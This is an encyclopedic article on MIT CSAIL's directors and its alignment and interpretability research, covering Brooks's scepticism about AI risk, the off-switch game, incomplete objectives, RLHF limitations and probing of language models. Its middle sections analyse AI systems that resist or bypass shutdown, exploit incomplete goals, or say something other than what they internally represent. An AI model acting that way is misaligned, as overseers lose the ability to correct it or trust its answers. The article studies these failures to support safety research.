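# MIT CSAIL: its directors and the leaders of its alignment and interpretability research

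## The laboratory, its directors since 2003, and what they have said about AI risk

The Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) is the largest research laboratory on the campus of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). MIT formed it on 1 July 2003 by merging the Laboratory for Computer Science with the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and the new laboratory had over 600 people. Both earlier laboratories descended from Project MAC, a computing project that began on 1 July 1963 with a $2 million grant from the US defence research agency ARPA. Marvin Minsky, who ran the project's AI group, could not get the extra office space he wanted in the late 1960s, and in 1970 he made the group a separate laboratory.

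CSAIL is a loose federation of research groups. Each group has a principal investigator, a professor or senior scientist who leads it, raises its money and chooses its problems. The groups' subjects range from theory and computer systems to robotics, language and computational biology. Since early 2020 the laboratory has belonged to MIT's Schwarzman College of Computing, and MIT's vice president for research also oversees it. The director represents the laboratory and helps raise money. In the essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, Brooks (2017) recalled having to help raise funds for over 90 groups as director. Directors do not set the groups' research agendas, so their opinions on AI risk are personal and do not bind the three CSAIL professors whose work bears most on AI safety (Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who leads an alignment group, Jacob Andreas, who studies language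 models, and Aleksander Madry, who works on robust machine learning).

AI alignment means making AI systems pursue what their users, designers and society intend. Interpretability means examining a trained model's internal workings to find out what it represents and computes. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanent loss of human control. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which states that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center lists Hadfield-Menell and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark among the signatories, and it confirmed signatures by email or personal contact.

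Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and CSAIL's first director, had by then been arguing against that view for more than eight years. He ran the AI Lab from 1997 to 2003 and CSAIL from 2003 to 2007, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Victor Zue then led CSAIL until 2011 and Anant Agarwal until 2012. Daniela Rus has been director since.

### Brooks's case against existential risk

Brooks co-founded iRobot, which invented the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He is now a professor emeritus and a co-founder of Robust AI, whose robot carts work in warehouses and factories (Winn, *Helping robots fit into the human workplace*, 2026). In a November 2014 essay, which Robohub carried as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he wrote that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years".

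Brooks argued that a malevolent machine would need intentions, enough understanding of people to outwit them, and hands or other tools that could beat theirs. Machine learning in 2014 provided none of these. It could sort pictures into those with cats and those without, but it had no goals and no grasp of what a cat is or why a cat is more like a dog than a salamander. He thought the Roomba was perhaps the robot with the most volition then in use. It finds its way around rearranged furniture and circles a dirty patch until the rattle of grit stops, but it treats a person as one more obstacle. He wrote that, with spectacular luck, the next thirty years would bring AI with the intentionality of a lizard.

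Brooks's argument is weakest on timing. He cited an analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 forecasts, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. They found no difference between the forecasts of experts and laypeople, and that forecasters tended to place its arrival 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks concluded that nobody knows, but his essay relies on an estimate of centuries, which by that reasoning is no better supported than an estimate of twenty years.

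Brooks's later essays distinguish performance, which is how well a system does one task, from competence, which is the wider ability one would credit to a person who did that task equally well. People infer competence from performance all the time, and with other people they are mostly right. A stranger who gives clear directions in your language can probably also explain how to pay on the bus. With machines the inference fails. *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) uses the example of chess programs, which beat every human player but cannot teach the game, because they cannot explain why a move is good except that it leads to a part of the search tree where the opponent has worse options. In 2017 Brooks gave the example of an image-labelling system of that year, which could caption a photo as people playing Frisbee in a park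 but could not answer what shape a Frisbee is, whether a person can eat one, or whether a three-month-old can play. On his view, people who fear runaway AI see a machine's performance, wrongly assume it has the competence a human would have, and extrapolate from that.

Models that take in both pictures and text now answer all those Frisbee questions, so the examples are out of date. Brooks made a blunter claim in the same essay, that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. He used it to show how far off AI systems that do AI research must be. Coding models now write and repair whole applications, and AI systems take a growing part in AI research. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) grants that coding assistants have made real progress, though he calls the field narrow.

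The distinction between performance and competence is still useful. When Brooks first tried ChatGPT, to move a compiler to Apple's M1 chips, it gave him library functions with plausible names that did not exist. That is performance without competence in exactly his sense, and a good reason to check a model's output. But the distinction doesn't show how soon models will gain the abilities they lack, and his argument about existential risk depends on an estimate of that timing.

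Brooks distinguishes the fear of machines that hate people from the fear of machines whose values differ from ours, and in 2017 he rejected both. The usual example of the second is a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips, and which turns all the matter it can reach into them. Brooks argued that no such program could exist, because anything clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the trouble it was causing. He called mathematical proof of alignment a vain hope, since large teams cannot prove even a 1,000-line program safe from hackers. He added that people lived for thousands of years with horses, which are strong and have desires of their own, without any such proof. He also expected plenty of warning, because annoying machines would come first and then belligerent ones, long before any hostile superintelligence, and people would adjust the technology and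 their surroundings along the way.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has long made the best reply, which is that a capable machine with the wrong objective is dangerous even without malice. Such a machine could predict what people want and still pursue something else, just as a confidence trickster understands his victim's wishes and uses that knowledge against him. Brooks partly concedes the point about objectives. He complains about advertisements for flights to a city he has already bought a ticket for, and blames poorly designed evaluation functions, which is another name for a wrong objective. He sees this as a case of dumb software, while Russell worries about the same fault in capable software.

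Horses are a poor comparison because they can't out-plan their riders. The point about warning is much better. If abilities arrive in steps and the early failures are visible, people get chances to correct them. How reassuring that is depends on how quickly abilities advance, and Brooks's record on that question is unusually easy to check.

### His dated predictions

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a table of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to score them every New Year's Day until 2050. In the 2026 scorecard, he judged that they had "held up pretty well" and that he had been a little too optimistic overall. That summer, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he settled seven more before their dates, leaving 19 open.

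Most of the entries are forecasts that something will arrive "no earlier than" some year. Such a forecast is wrong only if the thing arrives before then, so a sceptic who names distant years will often be marked correct. The entries worth looking at are those where the thing did arrive.

Driverless taxis are the hardest case for Brooks. In 2018 he said that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a restricted area. By the start of 2025 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had a service in San Francisco, and Brooks admits that it looks and feels like the one he described. He does not accept that he was wrong, because remote staff advise cars that get stuck. A power cut on 20 December 2025 provided some evidence that those staff are important. It put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and stationary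 Waymos blocked junctions. The company said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm what to do, and those requests had piled up.

Even so, Brooks marks his own prediction generously. Nobody sits at the wheel, the remote staff give instructions but do not steer, and an ordinary reader of the 2018 sentence would say that what it describes had happened about eight years early. Brooks also applies his definition unevenly. In a companion entry, he predicted that such services would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, and in July 2026 he agreed to count cars with remote helpers for that prediction. Counting them does not put the prediction at risk, because Waymo served five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026.

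He predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, out of work that somebody had already published. He counts large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT, as a hit. They took hold in 2023, and *Attention Is All You Need* had introduced their core design in June 2017. He says he had no idea it would be language models and was lucky with the year. But LLMs are deep learning on a larger scale, as he explains in his own scorecard. He had also expected press stories by 2020 that the era of deep learning was over, and whatever the press wrote, it was not over. He was right about the date but wrong about a move beyond deep learning, which was the more important part of the prediction for anyone worried about AI.

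He counts one of his predictions as a miss. He had tentatively predicted that a conversational agent that keeps long-term context and does not fall into recognisable patterns would be deployed in 2025. In January 2026 he wrote that he had been too optimistic, because an LLM has no lasting memory beyond the text it is given and would need some side mechanism to supply one. He may be too hard on himself, since commercial assistants already have a crude mechanism of this kind: they store notes from one conversation to the next.

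His predictions outside the table were less accurate. In January 2024 he warned that another AI winter, a collapse of interest and funding, might be "just around the corner", as the Los Angeles Times quoted in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). No winter had come by December 2026. Two years after the warning, he was writing about massive investment and the craziest hype of his fifty years in the field.

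His cautious predictions about robots have held up. He wrote in 2018 that before 2025 no laboratory would demonstrate a robot carrying a parcel from a van to the inside of a front door, and in January 2026 he still knew of no such demonstration. He was similarly cautious about a robot that can help an old person out of bed, into the bath and onto the toilet, and he knew of no demonstration of that either. He had expected research money to go to that problem as populations aged, but it did not.

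Brooks (2026) has since drawn a general rule from cases like these in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He allows ten to twenty years for a research idea to become a solid laboratory demonstration, twenty or more for software to spread, and over fifty years of wide use before a technology reshapes the world's economy. When a reader suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, he called this the "this time is different" mistake. His history is sound for cars, containers and Linux. ChatGPT fits the twenty-year figure poorly, since it had hundreds of millions of users within three years of its release in November 2022. Brooks could answer that using a chatbot is not the same as rebuilding a business around one, and he would be right about many businesses.

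### Why he thinks humanoid robots will not learn to use their hands

In September 2025, Brooks published *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, his fullest recent technical argument. It bears on risk because his 2014 list of what a dangerous machine would need included hands, or tools as good as hands. Brooks starts with turning speech into text, labelling images and producing language, three successes of end-to-end learning, in which a network learns the whole path from input to output from examples.

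He says that in all of them, engineers first built a front end that gave the network the right data. Speech systems cut the sound into frames of perhaps 25 milliseconds and split those into frequency bands, using methods from telephone engineering. Image systems apply the same small pattern detectors everywhere in the picture, an arrangement Kunihiko Fukushima modelled on the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Language models break text into fragments called tokens, of which there are about 50,000 for English, and turn each token into a list of numbers (12,288 in GPT-3).

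Touch has no such front end, because nobody has developed technology to record, store and play back touch. Yet the hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks points to two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are numb, and she fumbles and takes four times as long. Tesla and the start-up Figure train their humanoids on video of people at work, which contains no record of force or touch.

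He also thinks the companies are teaching the wrong thing. Their systems learn a policy, a rule that maps the current sensor readings straight to the next action, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He concludes that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Scientific American reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had called it "a few-years-away problem" that March.

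Brooks is convincing about the data. His forecast is less secure, for a reason he supplies himself: language models became fluent from text alone, when nearly everyone in the field, Brooks included, expected that a machine would first need some grounding in the physical world. Video could also be a poor source of data and still be good enough. Better data are on the way too, some of them from CSAIL, where Pulkit Agrawal's group fixed a robot hand to a glove so that a person's fingers drive the robot's fingers while touch sensors record the contact. Slow progress with hands would not settle the question of risk, because Brooks's 2014 list said hands "and/or other tools", and access to computer networks, money and willing people would give a system other tools.

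### Zue, Agarwal and Rus

Zue was the last director of the Laboratory for Computer Science before the merger, and he took over from Brooks in 2007. He works on computers that understand speech. Agarwal, a specialist in computer architecture, directed CSAIL for about a year and left to run edX, the online-course venture of MIT and Harvard. Neither is known for a position on existential risk.

Rus is a roboticist like Brooks, and her public position resembles his without the polemics. In *Remarks on AI*, a speech from autumn 2017, Rus (2017) divided people into those whom AI frightens and those whom it excites, and put herself among the excited. She added that part of her job was to listen to the frightened and explain why she saw things differently. She began her explanation by saying that AI is a very powerful tool, neither good nor bad in itself. In 2024 she and the writer Gregory Mone published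 *The Mind's Mirror: Risk and Reward in the Age of AI*. MIT CSAIL sent the White House science office recommendations for the US AI action plan in 2025.

Her most recent statements date from July 2026, when she received a Bavarian state prize for technology. *Daniela Rus receives Bavarian Minister-President's High-Tech Prize* (Gordon and Shipps, 2026) quotes her as saying that there is no battle between humans and machines, and that together they form a system that can solve problems neither could solve alone. It also says that her work has long emphasised algorithms whose behaviour people can explain. The remarks about tools and partnership do not answer Russell's argument. Calling a tool neutral assumes that it does what its user means, which alignment researchers doubt. Explainable algorithms are a more substantial answer, because a person who can see why a machine acts has some chance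 of catching a wrong objective.

Her best example is the liquid neural network, which she helped invent. It is modelled on the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. Brooks has used the same worm as a reason for doubt. He pointed out in 2017 that biologists had known the wiring of its 302 neurons for decades and still could not simulate the animal. Rus and her colleagues borrowed design principles from the worm but did not try to simulate it.

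In an ordinary network a neuron adds up its inputs and passes on the result. In a liquid network the state x of each neuron changes continuously, according to a differential equation:

dx/dt = −[1/τ + f(x, I)]·x + f(x, I)·A

Here I is the input, τ is a fixed time constant, A is a learned constant and f is a small learned function. Collecting the terms in x gives the neuron's effective time constant, τ/(1 + τf). Since f depends on the input, so does the speed of the neuron's response. A smaller f makes the neuron respond more slowly and keep its past state for longer. The network is named for this changing time constant, which lets one neuron do work that would otherwise take several.

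Gordon and Shipps report that such networks can steer a vehicle through an unfamiliar environment with as few as 19 control neurons. That count excludes the conventional image network that first reduces the camera picture to a short list of features, which is much larger and no easier to interpret. Still, an engineer can plot the activity of the 19 neurons against the road and see what each one responds to. Nobody can do that by eye with a language model, which has hundreds of billions of adjustable weights, so the result does not apply to the systems that worry the signatories of the 2023 statement. Rus later founded Liquid AI with three former CSAIL colleagues, Ramin Hasani, Alexander Amini and Mathias Lechner. The company designs models to fit the hardware limits of the devices they run on.

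In 2018, during her directorship, CSAIL began a five-year collaboration with iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company. The US government sanctioned iFlytek in 2019, alleging that its technology was used for surveillance and human rights abuses in Xinjiang. That October, MIT said it would review its dealings with sanctioned firms, and in April 2020 it ended the iFlytek agreement, about three years early.

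## Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the Algorithmic Alignment Group

Dylan Hadfield-Menell is an associate professor of electrical engineering and computer science at MIT and runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group within CSAIL. He earned his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, where Stuart Russell was one of his advisers, and moved to MIT in the summer of 2021. The group was publishing by 2022. On his page, Hadfield-Menell describes the group's work as interpreting and evaluating the internals of AI models, learning from human feedback, and designing the social structures needed to oversee AI.

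Much of this goes back to theory Hadfield-Menell developed at Berkeley, partly in answer to sceptics. He told Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on existential risk from AI, that Russell kept meeting AI researchers who did not see why a machine would resist being switched off. Hadfield-Menell recommended a blog post by Rodney Brooks for the opposing view.

### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a human and a machine share one goal that only the human knows, so the machine must learn it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) gave the simplest version in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a machine observes someone's behaviour and infers the reward, or numerical goal, that would explain it. A robot that observed a person's morning routine this way and adopted the inferred goal would try to drink coffee itself. That problem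 is easy to fix, but a harder one is that the method assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching. Someone who wants a robot to learn will slow down, explain, and show it where the spare coffee is.

The cooperative game has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, and a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the current state, a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ describes what the human wants. At the start, θ is drawn at random. The human sees it, but the robot knows only how likely each value is. Both players then see every state and action and receive the same reward. This shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, though the rules require neither.

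In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If she maximises the value of her own output, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot concludes that she prefers paperclips and makes 90, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but a robot that expects to be taught will infer that she is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. Demonstrating a task as an expert would do it is therefore a poor way to teach, and a system that assumes expert demonstrations will misread people who are trying to help it.

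Games in which two players hold different private information are extremely hard to solve in general. Here θ is the only private information, so Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors could reduce the game to a problem for a single planner, in which the robot's current belief about θ replaces the full history. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues reduced the computation by a further exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational.

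Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games are mainly a tool for analysis. He said that building today's systems as solutions to these games would not meaningfully reduce existential risk, because methods for tracking uncertainty about goals were not good enough for systems that powerful.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues applied the idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which they presented at a conference in 2017. In the game, a robot is considering an action without knowing U, the action's value to the human. It can bypass her and act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

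Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows U and chooses correctly, she allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot does best by letting her decide, even without an instruction to obey, because her decision reflects information it lacks. The paper proves that this holds with a rational human whenever the robot believes good and bad outcomes are both possible.

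People make mistakes, though. If she errs with probability e in either direction, waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 8e = 6 − 14e, which falls to zero when e is about 0.43. Beyond that point this robot would switch itself off. A more confident robot does something worse. With the same payoffs and a higher chance that the action is good, its best alternative to waiting is to act without permission, and it takes far less human error to make that worthwhile:

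| Chance the action is good | Best option without the human | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Switch off (0) | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | Act (7) | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | Act (9.7) | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | Act (10) | 10 | 0% |

A constant error rate is a crude model of people. The paper uses a human whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise: she lets the action go ahead with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a more erratic person. With β at 10 and the payoffs above, she wrongly blocks the good action 27% of the time but wrongly allows the bad one only 12% of the time, and waiting is worth about 3.4. When the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

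Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how sharply her willingness to approve rises with U, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of her information, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is the robot's expected loss if her decision were random.

The obvious objection, shown in the last row of the table, is that a machine that is sure of its estimate defers only to a human who never errs. "The Off-Switch Game" proves this and argues that refusing to defer is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. Designers can't solve the problem by making every robot very unsure, because a robot with too little confidence is useless. In the paper's simulations, the resulting loss grew as the robot had more actions to choose from.

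Filan raised a stronger version of the objection, that a machine that learns from people will eventually learn all it can from them and then have no reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell answered that preferences drift, so there may always be more to learn, and that if the machine had resolved its uncertainty correctly, nobody would need the switch. He added that it is probably a mistake to build systems that become fully rational optimisers in the limit.

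That answer depends heavily on the word "correctly." *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what happens when the robot's model of human values has a bug. In the example, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability. One robot in ten has a sign error and values the risky action at 2 or 54. Such a robot takes the risky action even if the human orders it to shut down, because nothing she does can change those values. Half of these robots, or 5% of all cases, lose her 50, which lowers her average by 2.5 in a game where she can never win more than 2. If engineers hard-code the off switch so that the robot must obey it, she can average 0.9. The loss returns if the robot can avoid the situation in which the switch works.

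Hadfield-Menell's later work with Smitha Milli partly supports Carey's view. They studied a repeated game in which a person recommends one of ten actions each round and the robot may do something else. He told Filan that irrelevant features in the robot's model did little harm, because the robot learned to ignore them. But when the model left out features that people cared about, the robot could become confidently wrong, sometimes disobeying in the first round. He concluded that plain obedience is the better policy for a long initial period unless the designers have good reason to think they have identified everything relevant. Designers of a general-purpose system will rarely have such a reason, so Carey seems to be right in practice.

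The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Garber, Subramani and colleagues including Russell, drops that assumption. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files, written for either the old or the new version of an operating system. The assistant knows which version the code is for, and the user knows which version she has. Old code on a new system fails harmlessly (a payoff of −1), while new code on an old system crashes the computer (−5). Matching code is worth 3 on the old system and 5 on the new. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the average payoff is 1. If it asks only about new code and runs old code right away, the average is 1.75. So the best policy sometimes is to act without asking a perfectly rational user, even with no bug and no conflict of goals. Garber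 and colleagues also found cases where giving the human more information makes the machine defer less.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions the assumptions about the machine, which might not value learning or might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer. A weaker form of the central insight still holds. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that, with a fallible human, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. However, uncertainty is far from enough to guarantee that it will.

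### Why optimising an incomplete goal ends in harm

The off-switch game assumes a machine designed to account for the possibility that its goal is wrong. Most systems follow the goal they are given literally, even though it usually leaves things out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares these incomplete goals to employment and commercial contracts, which never cover every eventuality, a problem economists and lawyers have studied for decades.

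In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, first presented in 2020, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when leaving things out of a robot's goal does damage. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, but the robot's goal includes only J of them, with J smaller than L. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, increasing one attribute reduces another.

Their example is a site that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total value is the sum of the four. Because resources are limited, the squares of the four numbers cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose the site starts at 3, 3, 6 and 6, a total of 18, and that no attribute can fall below zero. An algorithm told to raise only revenue and engagement might first move to 5, 5, 5 and 5, so its early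 results would look good, with the total rising to 20, the highest possible. But it will keep going, because the sum of revenue and engagement is highest at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where total value is 14.1, lower than at the start.

In that example the damage is limited because diversity and well-being cannot go below zero. The main theorem covers cases where some omitted attribute can fall much further. It gives conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete goal eventually leaves people worse off by any given amount, whichever attributes the goal includes and whichever algorithm optimises it. Roughly, the conditions are that any sufficiently extreme state of the world is either impossible or bad, and that an omitted attribute can get bad enough before reaching its floor. Diminishing returns are usually enough to meet the first condition. The tenth unit of revenue is worth less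 than the first, but the algorithm keeps reducing well-being to get it.

The theorem describes the limit of complete optimisation, so it doesn't show how soon the harm starts, and a weak optimiser may never reach that limit. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) counts the paper among several that discuss limiting optimisation power as a safeguard.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. In the first, the robot holds every unmentioned attribute constant, so gains on its own goal are real gains, but it is hard to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. In the second, the human keeps revising the goal so that it always covers what matters most at the time. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere with the revisions. The last condition is the off-switch problem again.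 In their model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome.

With Milli, Russell and others, Hadfield-Menell had earlier proposed inverse reward design, which treats the written goal as evidence about the real one. In one example, engineers train a robot in a park to reach pots of gold, preferring paths to grass, and then ship it to Hawaii, where there is lava. The goal gives lava some value, but no lava was present when the engineers tested it, so the robot cannot infer from that value what they wanted. A cautious robot therefore goes around the lava. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that his first attempt at such cautious planning failed completely. He eventually found that it failed because the designer has to specify what the robot should fall back on when it is unsure, which the robot cannot work out for itself.

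### From robots to language models

Language models turned incomplete goals into a practical problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to score well on those predictions. Hadfield-Menell told CNN, in a remark that MIT News quotes, that such systems learn to give responses "that people judge to be good". Human judgment is a proxy for the quality of an answer, and a judge who is tired, flattered or unfamiliar with the subject can prefer a worse one.

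*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Stephen Casper, Xander Davies and many others including Hadfield-Menell, made this case at length. It examined the human judgements, the model that predicts them and the final training, and separated faults that better engineering might fix from those it could not. Two of the faults that engineering could not fix are that people cannot reliably judge work they don't understand and that a single reward cannot represent people who disagree. The paper concluded that developers should not rely on RLHF alone. That conclusion still holds up, although developers have since added much more training on tasks that a program can check. This avoids the errors of tired human judges, but the goals can still be incomplete.

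The publication list of the Algorithmic Alignment Group shows how far it has moved towards language models since then. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), by Stewart Slocum, Asher Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, takes up disagreement. RLHF normally includes a penalty, of weight β, that keeps the new model close to the original. The penalty is a quantity called KL divergence, and it consists of two parts: a cross-entropy term, which punishes answers the original model would rarely give, and an entropy term, which rewards variety. One weight controls both. The paper gives them separate weights, α for entropy and β for cross-entropy, and the best model then gives each answer y a probability proportional to

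π₀(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α)

where π₀ is the original model and r is the learned reward.

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the original model gives both equally often. Standard reward learning gives A a reward log(0.6/0.4) higher than B's. With a single weight of 0.1, the trained model favours A by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. Setting α to 1 while leaving β at 0.1 restores the 60–40 split. Raising the sampling temperature, the usual way to get more varied text, has the same effect if applied to whole answers, but in practice software applies it word by word, which also introduces more errors. In the paper's reported experiments, the models did better on hard problems when allowed many attempts, and expressed a wider range of views. Reproducing a 60–40 split seems right for matters of taste but wrong for arithmetic.

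Measuring whose views a model's answers reflect is also difficult. Researchers often put survey questions to a model and compare its answers with those of people in different countries. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell tested the assumptions behind this method. They found that answers shifted with the format of the question, that a model's position on some cultural dimensions did not predict its position on others, and that prompting a model to adopt a culture's outlook had erratic effects. Survey results that attribute national values to a chatbot may therefore reflect the format of the questionnaire more than the chatbot itself.

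*Open-Universe Assistance Games* (2025), by Rachel Ma and colleagues, addresses the worst weakness of the Berkeley theory, the missing feature. The 2016 game needs a complete list of possible goals in advance. In the new version, a language model instead proposes goals in plain words during a conversation, and the system estimates how likely each one is from what the user says. Ma and her colleagues tested it on grocery shopping and on a simulated household robot, where it did better than a version that did not track goals explicitly. The users were simulated too, so the result is encouraging but is weaker evidence of how well the method would infer real people's goals. The group has also studied what happens inside models, including work with Jacob Andreas on why a model's answers can disagree with its internal representation of the truth.

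### Policy work and public views

Casper, a doctoral student in the group until 2026, is the first author of its best-known policy papers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that outside auditors need to do more than send a model questions and read its replies. Access to the model's weights and internal activations lets them search for failures more efficiently, and retraining it slightly can reveal abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. They also need documents about how the developer built and tested it. The obvious objection is that giving more people access to the weights makes a leak more likely. Auditors could work on the developer's premises or through an interface that runs their tests without releasing the weights. This would address most of the security concern but leave the developer in control of the conditions of the audit.

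*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Casper, David Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, argues against waiting for strong evidence of harm before regulating AI. Developers hold much of the evidence and have little reason to publish it, so the paper calls for early rules that make them produce it. Critics can fairly reply that rules written before anyone understands a technology may focus on the wrong dangers. Hadfield-Menell has some sympathy with this view. In an undated interview with Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he said he is wary of overly prescriptive regulation for new technology. The criticism applies less to disclosure requirements than to limits on design. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a public catalogue of AI systems that act with little supervision, found that developers published plenty about what their agents could do but little about how they managed the risks,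 which showed why disclosure requirements might be needed.

Casper went further in an interview with Shapira (2026) just after finishing his doctorate, suggesting that the bottleneck may be people's ability to govern AI well, more than their ability to invent nearly foolproof technical safeguards.

Hadfield-Menell signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but the worry he describes on the Future of Life Institute's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell* page is that AI gives people what they can measure and diverts more and more resources towards those simple goals. He told Schmidt Sciences that he would not rule out an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, but finds it more questionable than its early proponents did. He expects the feedback to run through many organisations rather than within one digital entity, though the growing use of AI for research inside individual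 laboratories is some evidence against this. In the same interview, he said that a minimum standard of safety is that a system with a badly specified goal should still leave people no worse off than if they had no system.

On 30 April 2026, Hadfield-Menell moderated a panel on alignment at MIT, which Diehl (2026) describes in *The crucial human component in computing and AI*. He asked who decides which values go into an AI system, and how to account for distortion as those values pass from user to machine. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, replied that an AI should be like a judge who has good character but still works within the rules.

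## Jacob Andreas and research on how language models work inside

Jacob Andreas leads CSAIL's Language and Intelligence Group. Like Hadfield-Menell, he earned his doctorate at Berkeley, though in language processing. MIT CSAIL's *Jacob Andreas* page describes the group's goal as a future in which everyone can use software in the languages they already speak. The group studies a wide range of subjects, including sperm whale calls, on which it published a study with Daniela Rus in 2024. Andreas had just received tenure when Zewe (2026) profiled him that November in *Learning the language of machine learning*. He told Zewe that researchers now need external tools to see what a model is doing, but might instead "train models to talk about themselves in a way that is accurate".

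Andreas's group spent years building external tools before it began training models to describe themselves. It still needs those tools because they supply the answers the models learn from.

### Reading a model's internal states

Each layer of a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an activation. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given fact out of these activations. To build one, a researcher runs the model on many texts for which she knows whether the fact holds, and records each activation h. She then fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive when the fact holds and negative when it doesn't, and tests the probe on new texts.

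*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) showed that two language models, BART and T5, had learned to keep track of a changing situation from text alone. Some of the texts described someone draining and mixing coloured liquids in a row of beakers, step by step. A linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums of a model's activations, could recover the current state of each beaker.

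However, a probe can succeed by finding information that the model never uses, because activations retain a great deal of information about the input. A powerful probe may even compute the answer itself. A linear probe is less likely to do that, but it can still find information that the model doesn't use.

Causal intervention tests whether a model uses information in its internal state by editing that state and seeing whether the output changes. Li and colleagues encoded one story that ended with someone emptying the first beaker and another that ended with someone emptying the second. They then copied the activations for the second beaker from the second story into the first. Neither story described two empty beakers, but after the swap the model tended to write continuations that made sense only if both were empty. This is evidence that the model uses those activations. It is weaker evidence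 that the model uses the exact pattern the probe found, because the swap moved everything the model had encoded about that beaker.

Researchers can test whether a model knows a fact by asking it or by probing it, and the probe is often more accurate. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023), which Andreas wrote with Kevin Liu, Stephen Casper and Hadfield-Menell of the alignment group, reports that this was often only because the probe was better calibrated on uncertain questions. Some people had concluded instead that models know the truth and say something else. The paper sorts disagreements between the model and the probe into three classes. In confabulation, the model answers confidently while the probe is unsure. In deception, both are confident and they conflict. In heterogeneity, each does better on different questions. In some cases, combining the two gave more accurate answers than either alone.

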